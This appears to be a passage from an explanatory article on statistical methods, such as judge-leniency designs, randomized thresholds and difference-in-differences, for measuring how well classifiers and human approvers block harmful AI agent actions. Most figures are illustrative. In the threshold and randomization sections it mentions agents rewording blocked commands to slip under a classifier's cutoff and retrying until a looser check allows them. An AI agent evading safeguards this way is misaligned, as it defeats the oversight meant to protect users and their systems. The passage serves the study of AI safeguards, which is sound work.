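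Kleinberg and colleagues also considered whether the algorithm was optimizing the wrong outcome. Judges may care particularly about violent crime or racial inequality, so they could still reject decisions made by an algorithm that reduces total crime. The researchers estimated that the algorithm would reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, and could do so while also reducing racial disparities.

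A company testing an agent safeguard should expect the same objection. The invented example counts deleting a scratch file and publishing a password as one harm each, so the 25 harms approver A let through might all be minor while the candidate's 15 include several serious ones. Repeating the contraction for serious harms alone would reveal this, though there would be fewer harms to count.

Other researchers have since used the approach outside the courtroom. In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2025) cite a 2022 study of immigration enforcement that relied on quasi-random assignment to prisons with different release rates. They describe contraction as a heuristic and offer a more formal treatment based on instrumental variables. None of this work measures how well a classifier would judge agent actions.

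### Predicting the missing outcomes

Contraction uses only the most lenient decision-maker's log to evaluate the candidate, and it handles only yes-or-no outcomes. In 2020, Riku Laine, Antti Hyttinen and Michael Mathioudakis proposed a Bayesian method that avoids both restrictions by predicting the missing outcomes.

Their model assumes that decisions and outcomes depend on recorded features and on an unrecorded factor that the decision-maker could see. It also allows decision-makers to differ in leniency. The analyst fits the model to the whole data set, draws many plausible values for each missing outcome, calculates the candidate's failure rate for each set of values and averages those rates.

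The approvers' decisions also help with the predictions. If an approver blocks a command that looks harmless in the log, the model treats it as likely that the approver saw something worrying when the approver is very lenient, and as less likely when the approver is very strict. In tests on synthetic and real data, the three researchers found their estimates more accurate than those from contraction.

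The method can go beyond the most lenient approver's limit, but only by using the model's assumptions in place of missing data. Those assumptions could easily be wrong for agent logs. Users reject some commands because the agent has misunderstood the task, and a model built on the assumption that these rejections were responses to danger would overestimate the harm blocked actions would have done. The mistake might not show up in the data, since those actions never ran.

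### Trials in which people still decide

A company may not want to give an untested classifier control over real actions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues propose a trial in which a person decides every case but sees the AI's recommendation only in a random subset. The recommendation must affect the outcome only through the person's decision. For agents, the company could show the classifier's verdict on a random half of its permission prompts.

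The trial can show exactly how much the recommendations help, even though the harm prevented by each block remains unknown. Let w be the cost of a needless block relative to the cost of allowing a harmful action, and let μ be the share of all proposed actions that would cause harm if executed. An approver's loss is

loss = H + w × (share of actions blocked needlessly).

Nobody can observe the needless blocks directly. But the approver blocks a share 1 − p of all actions, and μ − H of all actions are both blocked and harmful, so the needless blocks must be the rest:

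share blocked needlessly = (1 − p) − (μ − H).

Substituting this into the loss gives

loss = (1 + w)H − wp + w(1 − μ).

The last term contains the unknown μ, but random assignment makes it the same in both halves of the trial. The difference in loss is therefore

(1 + w) × (difference in H) − w × (difference in p),

and the company can measure everything in it. D'Amour points out that people who already compare acceptance rates and failure rates in randomized trials need to change little, since the result is a weighted combination of the two.

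The formula also works for two ordinary approvers. If one harm is as bad as 30 needless blocks, w is 1/30. Approver B lets through 35 more harms and allows 700 more actions per 10,000 than approver A. B's extra loss is 31/30 × 35 − 700/30, or about 12.8, so moving from A to B is as bad as adding 12.8 harms with no reduction in needless blocks. This calculation uses only each approver's totals, so it doesn't require monotonicity, and a company can use it to choose between two existing approvers even if the stricter one sometimes allows an action that the other blocks.

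For a classifier acting alone, the trial gives a range instead of an exact answer. The uncertainty again comes from actions that people blocked and the classifier would allow. D'Amour shows that with a single group of human decisions, the width of the range is (1 + w) times the share of such actions. Using both halves of the trial can narrow the range.

Suppose each half contains 10,000 actions and the classifier alone would allow 9,000 of them. The users' decisions on those 9,000 might look like this.

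| Result | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| User allowed it, no harm | 8,840 | 8,850 |
| User allowed it, harm | 40 | 5 |
| User blocked it, outcome unknown | 120 | 145 |

Apart from chance variation, random assignment gives the two groups of 9,000 the same proportion of harmful actions. The right-hand column shows that at least 8,850 actions in each group are harmless, and the left-hand column shows that at least 40 are harmful. That leaves 110 uncertain, so the classifier alone would let through between 40 and 150 harmful actions. Using only the more lenient half would give a range of 40 to 160.

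Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that the range cannot be narrowed further without more assumptions about the people's decisions. Using both halves improves on using the more lenient half alone only if each half allows some actions that the other would block. If users who saw no recommendation had allowed everything that the other users allowed, the left-hand column would have had the larger number in both of the first two rows, and including the other users would not have narrowed the range.

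Liu and colleagues look for improvements that hold whatever the missing outcomes would have been. They measure an existing algorithm's accuracy for each of two groups of people and how equally it treats the groups. In one version, equal treatment means giving both groups favorable decisions at the same rate. An algorithm is on the frontier if no alternative does better on one of these measures without doing worse on another.

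The method checks whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier. If none would, it can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. A company could apply this to a safeguard, with new and experienced users as the two groups. The company would not need a lenient approver or random assignment, but the test might often be inconclusive if many actions were blocked. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its empirical applications are in development.

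### Training a classifier on incomplete outcomes

All these methods can test a finished classifier, but training one only on allowed actions creates a related problem. The training data would contain few examples of actions that earlier approvers consistently blocked, so the classifier might learn little about the most obviously dangerous commands.

As a remedy, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga et al., 2018) suggests adding labels to the training data where experts consistently make the same decision. If every approver blocks a certain kind of command, the developer would label those blocked commands as harmful. This is reasonable if the approvers agree because they recognize real danger. But if they all just dislike long, alarming commands, the new classifier will learn the same prejudice, and the added labels will make it look accurate.

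Chen and colleagues use disagreement instead. For each kind of action x, they estimate the probability of harm as

P(Y\* = 1 | x) = Cov(DY, Z | x) / Cov(D, Z | x),

where Z identifies the approver. With two approvers, the formula reduces to the ratio that gave the harm rate of marginal actions. Chen and colleagues use it for a larger group, namely all actions of kind x, including those that every approver would block.

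That requires the much stronger assumption that, among actions that look alike in the records, how dangerous an action is is unrelated to how much the choice of approver affects whether it is permitted. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is correct exactly when this condition holds, and they consider the condition too strong.

The comparison of A and B, where the ratio was 5%, shows why. If 5% were the harm rate of all actions, 500 of every 10,000 would be harmful. But B's log contains 60 harms and 300 blocked actions, so at most 360 could be harmful. The condition must therefore be false here unless recorded features explain the difference.

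When the exact formula fails, Chen and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest probabilities of harm consistent with the data for each kind of action. They then train the classifier to perform as well as possible in the worst case within those limits. The same training procedure works with exact probabilities, where it gives mistakes more weight the further the estimated probability is from one-half.

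The one-half threshold would need to change for agents. It treats a missed harm and a needless block as equally bad, so a classifier trained this way would allow any action with less than a 50% chance of causing harm. If one missed harm is as bad as 30 needless blocks, the classifier should block an action when its probability of harm exceeds 1/31, or about 3.2%.

A developer who controls the approver can also collect missing outcomes by allowing some doubtful cases. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) studies how to balance the losses from these experiments against the value of the information they provide. In IBM Research's (2021) slides on the work, accepting a case earns 1 − c if it succeeds and −c if it fails, while rejecting it earns nothing. Later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

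If a harm is 30 times as bad as a needless block, c is 30/31, and a developer with nothing left to learn would allow only actions that are at least 96.8% likely to be safe. Early on, accepting somewhat riskier cases can be worthwhile because their outcomes improve later decisions. Wei shows that when all cases look alike, the best policy accepts them as long as their estimated chance of success stays above a threshold, which rises as outcomes accumulate.

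Such experiments make more sense for small loans than for commands that might delete a production database. A lender can limit the damage from one bad loan, but a single harmful agent action could do far more harm than the average used in the calculation. Contraction and the human-decided trials avoid this problem because they never let the candidate run an action that the existing approver has blocked.

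## When are agent actions assigned to approvers as good as randomly?

The two-approver estimate is right only if both approvers receive similar actions, and even a slight difference in risk can distort it. Courts and patent offices rarely assign cases randomly, so researchers argue that the way the institution runs prevents anyone from matching cases to decision-makers, and then look for evidence against that argument. We need a similar argument for agent products, but it would fail for most of the differences in strictness that exist today.

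### Rotations, queues and serial numbers

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) argues that New York City assigns cases to bail judges as good as randomly. A supervising judge in each county courthouse schedules the bail judges for day and night shifts. Judges can request particular days, but different judges still cover the same kind of shift within a month. Most defendants appear shortly after arrest, and a coordinator spreads them evenly over the open courtrooms, so police and lawyers can hardly predict which judge will hear a case. The rotation also doesn't line up with the schedules of prosecutors or public defenders, so researchers can separate a judge's effect from that of the lawyers working the same shifts.

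The three economists compared judges only within a cell, meaning the same courtroom, shift, day of the week, month and year. One cell might be Wednesday nights in a Brooklyn courtroom in January 2012. They dropped cells with only one judge or fewer than 100 cases. They also excluded cases that ended at the hearing, and checked that the choice of judge did not affect whether a case ended there. After these and other exclusions, 595,186 of the 1,458,056 arraignments remained, heard by 268 judges.

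The US patent office first sends each application to an art unit, a group of examiners who specialize in one technology. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues explain that many units then assign applications by the last digit of the serial number, and others give each application to the first available examiner. Neither rule depends on how good the invention is. Researchers compare examiners only within the same art unit and year, because units handle different technologies and their staff changes over time.

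For agents, a comparable cell could contain the actions that one agent model takes with one kind of tool, in one organization, during one week. Narrower cells remove more of the differences between approvers' caseloads but leave fewer actions to compare.

### Users, queues and on-call reviewers

When users approve their own agents' actions, each user's work determines which actions they review. One user may be strict because the agent can reach a customer database, and another lenient because the agent is working in a scratch folder. An analyst can compare users with similar tools, projects and access rights, but this can't account for what users know that isn't recorded in the logs.

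Users also influence which actions reach them. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These choices remove a lenient user's easiest approvals from the prompt log, so the remaining prompts make that user look stricter. An analyst can correct this bias by counting every action a user's rule lets through as allowed by that user.

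Comparing each user with themselves over time looks more promising, because people tire. In Anthropic's planted-command study, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary sessions, though, the work also changes. An agent might spend the first hour reading and editing and the last ten minutes pushing code to a shared server, so late actions could be both more dangerous and less closely reviewed.

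A shared review queue is closer to how the patent office assigns applications. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro, built and then shelved when auto mode came out. It sent each action to a small model, automatically approved the routine ones (about 90%) and passed anything sensitive to Slack for a person to review. If several people staffed such a queue and software gave each request to the next free reviewer, assignment within a shift would be close to random.

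In an open chat channel, however, reviewers pick which requests to answer. Cautious reviewers might leave alarming commands to colleagues, or a database specialist might take every database request. The remedy is to have software assign each request, record that first assignment, and use it in the analysis even when someone else answers.

With on-call rotations, the actions a reviewer sees also depend on when the reviewer works. The night shift may get mostly unattended jobs, and during an outage a hurried reviewer may face risky repairs. The analyst can control for the regular patterns by comparing reviewers only within the same queue, shift, weekday and month, and can drop the hours around outages.

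A rotation also assigns a whole shift at once. If one reviewer covers a night with 200 requests, all 200 share a single random assignment. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues therefore advise calculating statistical uncertainty by shift in such cases. The same reasoning applies to an agent session that sends 20 requests to one reviewer.

### Settings that organizations choose

Organizations differ considerably in how strict they make their safeguards, but not at random. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, Vorwerck found that teams working on core intellectual property had learned to adjust how permissive the classifier was to suit their work. Nuro's engineers block recursive deletes outright. The business software company Gusto routes its agents' connections to outside tools through a proxy with its own checks. A strict setting may therefore come with more valuable data, additional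 safeguards or both, and either could change the harm rate even if the approver had no effect.

Comparing an organization with itself over time controls for its fixed characteristics, but the organization may tighten its settings because something has just gone wrong. Suppose it normally has 10 harmful actions a month, has 20 in May by chance, and adopts a stricter configuration in June. Harm will probably fall back toward 10 even if the new configuration does nothing. The analyst therefore needs changes whose timing the organization did not choose, such as a vendor's update to its default rules, and a comparison group of organizations that did not get the update.

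### The flagged-session comparison

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions has the same problem, because the approval settings were chosen rather than randomly assigned. In that comparison, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. A model graded each session's severity from 0 to 10, and "serious" means 7 or above. Anthropic's example of that level is deleting rows from a production database. The gap held at every severity level the company tested.

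Some users leave auto mode when a session could do that kind of damage. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, switches it off for work on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more production-level harm even if users and the classifier are equally good at stopping it. Other habits make harm more likely in auto mode. Zhou once left an agent running in auto mode from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., and a seven-hour session has more chances to go wrong than a short one with someone watching.

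Many users also had no choice of mode for part of the period. The sessions came from May and June 2026, but auto mode reached the Pro plan only in the week of May 18 (Anthropic, *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*, 2026). Two weeks later it came to Bedrock, Vertex and Foundry, the cloud platforms through which many companies use Claude, where it worked only with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 (Anthropic, *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026*, 2026). Some of the gap could therefore reflect differences between plans or models. Comparing the same user's sessions in both modes, with the same model and in the same week, would remove these differences, but not the bias from users switching modes for dangerous tasks. Anthropic reports no such adjustment.

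Even random assignment to modes would not have made the comparison valid, because it covers only sessions that a safety pipeline had flagged. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 60 of which involve serious unrequested harm, and the pipeline catches all 60. The modes are equally safe. Suppose the pipeline also flags some harmless sessions, and more of them in auto mode because those sessions run longer.

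| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm, all flagged | 60 | 60 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 890 | 2,440 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 60 / 950 = 6.3% | 60 / 2,500 = 2.4% |

These invented figures reproduce Anthropic's percentages with no difference in safety. Other figures could just as easily reproduce them with auto mode having an even larger advantage than the percentages suggest. The interpretation also depends on what triggers a flag. If the pipeline flags dangerous attempts whether or not they ran, the flagged auto mode sessions include many in which the classifier blocked the attempt, and the 2.4% is closer to the share of attempts that got through.

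Anthropic could resolve this second problem by reporting how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode and grading a random sample of the sessions it didn't flag. Until then, the comparison is weak evidence that auto mode is safer.

### The change of default as an instrument

From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode by default. Users on Enterprise plans, the API and the cloud platforms still had to opt in. The change switched users' modes for a reason unrelated to their tasks, so it could serve as an instrument for the mode.

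The analyst would classify each session by whether its plan had the new default, whatever mode it actually ran in. Plans differ in their users and their work, so comparing levels of harm after August 14 won't do. The analyst compares changes instead, a method known as difference-in-differences. Let H be the number of harms per session and m the share of sessions in auto mode, and let Δ mean the change from before August 14 to after. Then

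effect of auto mode = [ΔH(new default) − ΔH(comparison)] / [Δm(new default) − Δm(comparison)].

The figures here are invented.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode share, plans with the new default | 30% | 75% | +45 points |
| Auto mode share, comparison plans | 20% | 25% | +5 points |
| Harms per 10,000 sessions, plans with the new default | 50 | 38 | −12 |
| Harms per 10,000 sessions, comparison plans | 40 | 36 | −4 |

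On the plans where the default changed, harms per 10,000 sessions fell by 8 more than on the other plans, and the share of sessions in auto mode rose by 40 percentage points more. Dividing −8 by 0.40 gives −20, so auto mode prevented 20 harms per 10,000 sessions among the sessions that the new default moved into auto mode. Comparing the plans only after the change would suggest that auto mode increased harm, because the plans with the new default still had 38 harms per 10,000 sessions, while the others had 36.

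The calculation assumes that, without the new default, harm would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Some people on the comparison plans also moved to auto mode, so the calculation also assumes that the mode has the same effect in both groups. An analyst can't verify either assumption but can repeat the calculation for earlier dates when no default changed. If the estimated effect on those dates is far from zero, harm was already changing by different amounts in the two groups.

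The result applies only to sessions that ran in auto mode because of the default, not to users who had already opted in or who kept manual approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, people on the affected plans who had set a different default in their settings file kept it but were asked once whether to switch. The sample has to include the people who declined, because without them it would again consist of people who chose their own mode.

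Some of the people who accepted may previously have bypassed permissions. Auto mode added an approver for them but replaced one for everyone else. Pooling the two groups would mix different comparisons, so the analyst should separate users by the mode they used in July and estimate the effect for each group.

Even if the users in the two modes are similar, the later actions in their sessions are not, because the mode changes what agents go on to do. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An analyst who wants the harm rate of marginal actions could use only the first shell command in each session, before either approver has had a chance to redirect the work.

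### What else changed in August and October

Other changes around August 14 could be mistaken for effects of the new default. On August 7, the day it announced the new default, Anthropic stopped charging users on the affected plans for the classifier's extra computation. Some people probably switched then, so the "before" period should end by August 6.

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list several more changes. Opus 5 came out on July 24 and Fable 5.1 on September 1. A new model shouldn't matter if every plan adopts it at the same speed, but since July, Enterprise administrators have been able to control which models their users can access. Enterprise plans also gained a security scanner for third-party plugins on August 6. If the scanner prevented harm in the comparison group, auto mode would look less effective than it was. The periods least affected by other changes are therefore July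 24 to August 5 and August 14 to 31, and the analyst should check the results without organizations that turned the scanner on.

The comparison group was also changing, for separate reasons. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) reports that the mode became available to all users on July 10. Until version 2.1.207, people on several cloud platforms had to enable it with a separate setting, according to Anthropic's documentation.

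Having millions of sessions doesn't solve these problems, because Anthropic assigned the default to a handful of plans, and an event that affects one whole plan does not average out over its sessions.

On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise users could serve as the comparison group, since their administrators were to receive an email before any change. It is better to compare them with Team users only, because Pro and Max users also gained access on October 21 to Duet, a new app in which Claude works as a proactive agent. Duet wasn't available on Team plans, and it may have drawn certain tasks away from the other apps. The comparison should end on November 5, when Enterprise plans received new security controls. The work in these apps may also differ from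 coding, so an analyst shouldn't pool these sessions with the August ones.

Anthropic could have avoided most of these problems by switching accounts with even-numbered IDs a month before the others. Each plan would then have had its own comparison group, and new models and features would have reached both groups at the same time. Companies often release features gradually, so choosing the order at random need not delay the release. Letting volunteers go first would lose this advantage, because they differ from users who wait.

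### Thresholds and inconsistent classifiers

A limited search found no published leniency study of agent approvals or content moderators, though it did not separately cover fraud review or code review. The closest study it found, *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022), uses a classifier's threshold instead of differences between reviewers. The classifier gives each comment a score between 0 and 1, and the probability of an intervention such as deletion jumps at the threshold. Comments just above and just below it should be nearly alike, so comparing what happens after them gives an estimate of the effect of intervening. In one example, the outcome was the number of interventions over the next seven days. Economists call this design a fuzzy regression discontinuity. It is "fuzzy" because crossing the threshold changes the probability of intervention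 but doesn't fully determine it.

An agent version would be even simpler when the outcome is harm if executed. Suppose a classifier blocks every action that scores above 70. Actions that score 69 run, so we can observe how often they cause harm. Unless danger jumps at exactly 70, actions that score 71 would have caused harm about as often. The method covers only actions close to the cutoff, and agents could undermine it by rewording a blocked command until it scores 68. The actions just below the cutoff would then include reworded versions of actions that had scored above it. An unusually large number of scores just below 70 would be a warning sign, and using only the first version of each command would reduce the problem.

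A randomized threshold test covers a wider range of actions. If each session is randomly assigned a threshold of 60 or 80, the marginal actions are those that score between the two, and the two groups of sessions should not differ systematically in other ways. This works only if the assignment is actually random. If a team first tries the looser threshold on its safest projects, the comparison has the same weakness as one between settings that organizations choose for themselves.

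A classifier built on a language model may also give different answers when it judges the same action twice, because such models often choose their words partly at random. This inconsistency would be a flaw in a safeguard, but it helps with estimation. When the same action is sometimes approved and sometimes blocked, the approved cases show what the blocked ones would have done.

To use this variation, a company would replay each stored input many times and record how often the classifier approves it. Suppose 1,000 actions each have an 80% chance of approval. About 800 ran, and eight of those caused harm. The other 200 or so differ from them only by luck, so about two would have been harmful. For actions with varying chances, let q be an action's probability of approval. The estimated number of harms if every action ran is

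sum of 1 / q over all allowed actions that caused harm.

A harmful action with a 2% chance of approval counts 50 times, so one such case can dominate the result. The method cannot estimate the effects of actions that the classifier never approves. The replay must also use the same model version, instructions and input as the original decision, or q will be wrong. Only the first judgment of an action should count, because agents often retry after a block.

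The amount of variation is unknown. In its March post, Anthropic reports error rates for each stage of its classifier but not how often the classifier gives different decisions on the same input. A company with stored inputs could measure this in an afternoon.

### Testing for balance

If actions are assigned to approvers at random, each approver should receive similar actions on average. A balance test checks this. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend repeating the main estimate's calculation with the outcome replaced by a characteristic of the case (here, the action).

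In the two-approver example, suppose 4.0% of approver A's actions and 4.7% of approver B's touch a production system. The balance estimate is

(4.7% − 4.0%) / (97% − 90%) = 0.10.

The imbalance should be close to zero, and with 10,000 actions on each side, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time. This scale also shows how much the imbalance could bias the estimate. If production actions are two percentage points more likely than others to cause harm, the imbalance adds about 0.10 × 2, or 0.2 points, to the estimated 5% harm rate of marginal actions. That would be tolerable alone, but an imbalance in a recorded characteristic suggests there may be others in characteristics nobody recorded.

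Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tested eight characteristics of 32,514 first-time patent applications from startups. One was significantly imbalanced at the 5% level, and none were at the 1% level. Eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result at the 5% level by chance about a third of the time, so finding one is unremarkable. Most of the imbalances were about ten times smaller than the estimated effects of getting a patent. In New York, a joint test of many characteristics gave p-values of 0.30 for white defendants and 0.10 for Black defendants. Neither is low enough to reject random assignment, though the second is less reassuring.

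Useful characteristics for agent actions include:

- the tool, and whether the command deletes, overwrites or sends anything;
- whether the target lies outside the project folder, in production or in a public repository;
- the agent's model and version;
- the user's experience, and whether the request named the target;
- the hour, the weekday and whether anyone was present.

A risk score from a separate classifier would also be useful if the company runs the same version on every action, including the blocked ones. The patent study similarly used the European Patent Office's decisions as an outside opinion on an application's quality.

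The characteristics compared must date from before the approver could influence them. If an approver is randomly assigned to each action separately, the test can include the number of earlier blocks in the session. If the same approver stays for the whole session, the approver partly determines that number, so a difference between approvers doesn't show whether the assignment was random. In that case, the test should use only the user's request, the initial state of the project and the agent's first action.

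Researchers calculate a reviewer's leniency for each case from that reviewer's other cases. Otherwise, the case would affect its own leniency measure. If a reviewer has made 20 decisions, one decision shifts their approval rate by five percentage points, so an unusually harmless request can make them look lenient.

### Randomizing within an accepted range

An operator who controls the approver can assign actions to strictness settings at random, instead of looking for cases where scheduling happened to do so. Many operators already accept a range of settings, because different teams use different ones or because nobody knows which threshold is best. Randomizing within that range lets the operator compare stricter and more lenient settings without using any they consider unacceptable.

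Suppose a company considers 60 and 80 equally defensible thresholds for blocking an action. It randomly assigns one to each session and keeps everything else about the safeguard the same. In sessions with a threshold of 80, actions scoring between 60 and 80 run, so the company can measure how often they cause harm, which it couldn't do if it always used 60. In sessions with a threshold of 60, the safeguard blocks those actions, and the company sees what agents do next. The company needs both groups to distinguish the harm these actions would cause if executed from the harm that blocking them prevents.

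Some actions should stay out of the experiment. For example, Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve "hard denies", a category that includes sending secrets to outside services. A company would keep such rules at both thresholds, so the test couldn't show what those actions would have done.

It is better to assign thresholds by session than by single action, because agents retry blocked actions. If each attempt had an even chance of facing the looser threshold, an action that only the looser threshold allows would get through within three attempts 87.5% of the time, and the two thresholds would hardly differ in practice. A rule based on the session's ID, much like the patent office's last-digit rule, ensures that every retry in a session faces the same threshold. If several agents work on one project, the whole project should get the same threshold, since a task blocked in one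 session could otherwise move to another session with a different threshold.

The analysis should keep every session in its original group. Claude Code returns decisions to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and this will happen more often under the stricter threshold. Moving those sessions to a "manual" group would remove the most troublesome work mainly from the stricter group. The company should also randomize separately within each team and model, start both thresholds on the same day, and not change the classifier partway through.

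A cautious company could instead give the looser threshold to only one session in ten, though it would then have to wait longer to see enough harms for a useful estimate. With human reviewers, the company doesn't need a new threshold, because it only has to randomly assign requests among the people it already trusts to answer them.

The records for such an experiment are becoming easier to collect. An October 15 update to Claude Code added the classifier's verdict and the permission mode to exported logs of tool decisions, so that customers can distinguish the classifier's blocks from those of fixed rules (Anthropic, 2026). The operator would still have to add the randomly chosen threshold and what happened after each action ran. The operator should also record the software version, because the logs change between versions. For example, Anthropic added a separate log event for stopped actions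 on October 21 and removed it six days later.

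## Do strict approvers block everything that lenient ones block?

The two-approver estimate also assumes monotonicity, which means that the stricter approver blocks everything the more lenient one blocks. Random assignment gives the approvers similar actions but doesn't guarantee monotonicity. Judges often violate this assumption, although the resulting errors in court studies seem to be small. For agents, whether the assumption holds depends on which approvers an analyst compares. It holds when the approvers are the same classifier at two thresholds, but replacing a person with a classifier or upgrading the classifier probably violates it.

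### One ranking, different cutoffs

In 2002, the economist Edward Vytlacil proved that monotonicity amounts to a simple picture of how people decide. Everyone ranks the cases in the same order, and they differ only in where they draw the line. Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design*, express this as a threshold rule, which carries over easily to agents. Give each action a position V between 0 and 1, with the actions spread evenly from the least objectionable to the most. An approver with leniency p then decides

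D = 1 if V ≤ p, and D = 0 otherwise.

Approver A, with 90% leniency, allows everything up to 0.90, and approver B, with 97% leniency, allows everything up to 0.97. The marginal actions are those between 0.90 and 0.97, which B allows and A blocks. A never allows an action that B blocks.

The shared ranking doesn't have to be a ranking by danger. Two approvers who judged commands purely by their length would satisfy monotonicity perfectly.

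Experts rank cases differently partly because they care about different things. Patent examiners weigh usefulness, novelty and non-obviousness, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think examiners probably differ in how much weight they give each. Reviewers of agent actions could differ in the same way. A reviewer who worries about deleted files might block 10% of actions, while one who worries about leaks might block only 3% but still block some uploads that the stricter reviewer allows.

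Differences in skill can also lead a strict approver to allow an action that a lenient one would block, even when both apply the same criteria. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a 2022 study of radiologists by David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu, in which skill accounted for about 40% of the variation in leniency. An approver who can't read shell scripts may block many of them to be safe, yet still approve a dangerous one that a more skilled and more lenient colleague would block.

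### How defiers distort the estimate

Let m be the share of actions that are marginal and d the share that are defiers, and let h(m) and h(d) be their harm rates. The ratio of extra harms to extra allowed actions is then

estimate = [m × h(m) − d × h(d)] / (m − d).

The marginal actions have a weight of m / (m − d), which is more than one, and the defiers have a negative weight of −d / (m − d). Rearranging gives the error:

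estimate − h(m) = d / (m − d) × [h(m) − h(d)].

Defiers don't bias the estimate if they have the same harm rate as the marginal actions. Otherwise, the error grows with the number of defiers and with the gap between the two harm rates.

In the earlier example, B allowed 700 more actions than A and let through 35 more harms, which gave an estimate of 5%. Suppose A would allow 100 of the actions that B would block. Then there must be 800 marginal actions, which B would allow and A would block, and the same logs are consistent with several different harm rates among them.

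| Harmful among the 100 defiers | Harmful among the 800 marginal actions | True marginal harm rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 4.4% | 5% |
| 5 | 40 | 5.0% | 5% |
| 20 | 55 | 6.9% | 5% |

The estimated harm rate can even be negative. If 20 of the defiers and 15 of the marginal actions were harmful, B would allow five fewer harmful actions than A despite allowing 700 more actions overall, and the estimate would be −0.7%.

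### Weaker conditions that are often enough

With more than two approvers, the pooled estimate can still be valid if strict approvers sometimes allow actions that lenient ones would block. *Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, 2023) proposes weaker versions of the usual assumptions, including average monotonicity, which requires that for each action, the approvers who would allow it are on average more lenient than those who would block it.

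Suppose the four approvers C, A, E and B have equal caseloads and allow 80%, 90%, 95% and 97% of actions. A and E would allow a certain database migration, while C and B would block it. Ordinary monotonicity fails because B would block an action that two stricter approvers would allow. But A and E have an average leniency of 92.5%, compared with 88.5% for C and B, so the action still has a positive weight. If C and B would allow it and A and E would block it, the weight would be negative.

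Average monotonicity helps only with the pooled estimate. Estimating a curve of marginal harm means comparing approvers two at a time, and with two approvers average monotonicity is the same as ordinary monotonicity.

Some negative weights are tolerable. Clément de Chaisemartin pointed out in 2017 that defiers cancel out marginal cases with the same average effect. In the last row of the table, if the marginal actions included a group of 100 of which 20 were harmful, that group would cancel out the defiers exactly, and 5% would be the correct harm rate for the other 700.

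The monotonicity assumption needs to be relaxed further for classifiers built on language models, because their answers can vary by chance. *Instrumental Variable Estimation When Compliance is not Deterministic* (2014) offers a weaker version called stochastic monotonicity. Suppose a strict configuration allows each of a group of similar commands with a probability of 80%, and a lenient one with a probability of 95%. If their answers vary independently, then in 4% of cases the strict configuration will allow a command that the lenient one blocks (0.80 × 0.05), and in 19% it will block a command that the lenient one allows (0.20 × 0.95).

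The 4% are defiers, but they differ from the 19% only by chance, so both groups should have the same harm rate and the subtraction should not bias the estimate. The estimate depends on the lenient configuration being at least as likely as the strict one to allow each kind of command. It then gives the most weight to the kinds for which the two probabilities differ most.

### Judges who vote on the same case

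We rarely see two people decide the same case, but in appeal courts several judges vote on each one. Sigstad, in *Monotonicity among Judges* (2026), used these votes to count violations of monotonicity directly. For example, Judges Coelho and Castro decided 59 cases together in one São Paulo courtroom. Coelho was stricter overall and in 14% of the cases (about eight), but Castro was stricter in 3% (about two). A comparison of these judges would therefore give the two defiers, the cases where Castro was stricter, a weight of −2/(8 − 2), or about −0.33.

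| | São Paulo Appeal Court | Brazilian Superior Court | US Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges on each panel | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Cases | 1,306 | 76 | 1,516 |
| Monotonicity violated | 35% | 49% | 42% |
| Average monotonicity violated | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| Strictest and most lenient judge in reverse order | 4.3% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Total negative weight in the pooled estimate | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

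BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026), a summary of the research, reports violations in up to half of the cases where judges disagree, so the rate among all cases would be lower. A case also counts as a violation if even one pair of judges votes against their usual order. In the São Paulo cases with a violation, about two of the ten possible pairs were out of order.

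The negative weights are much smaller than the violation rates, so the business school's summary encourages researchers to keep using the method. Sigstad gives an example that compares only the strictest and most lenient judges. If a decision's effect were 0.3 for most cases and 0.6 for the defiers, the error would be about 0.02 in São Paulo and less in the other two courts.

That reassurance may not carry over to agents, because harm rates can differ by far more than a factor of two, and a few very dangerous defiers can distort the estimate more than many ordinary ones would. Suppose marginal actions cause harm 1% of the time and defiers 50% of the time. With the negative weight of 0.065 from Sigstad's São Paulo illustration, the estimate would be 1.065 × 1% − 0.065 × 50%, or −2.2%.

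The strictest and most lenient judges rarely swapped places, which suggests that a company with several approvers should, as a precaution, prefer pairs that are far apart in leniency.

### Tests that use one decision per case

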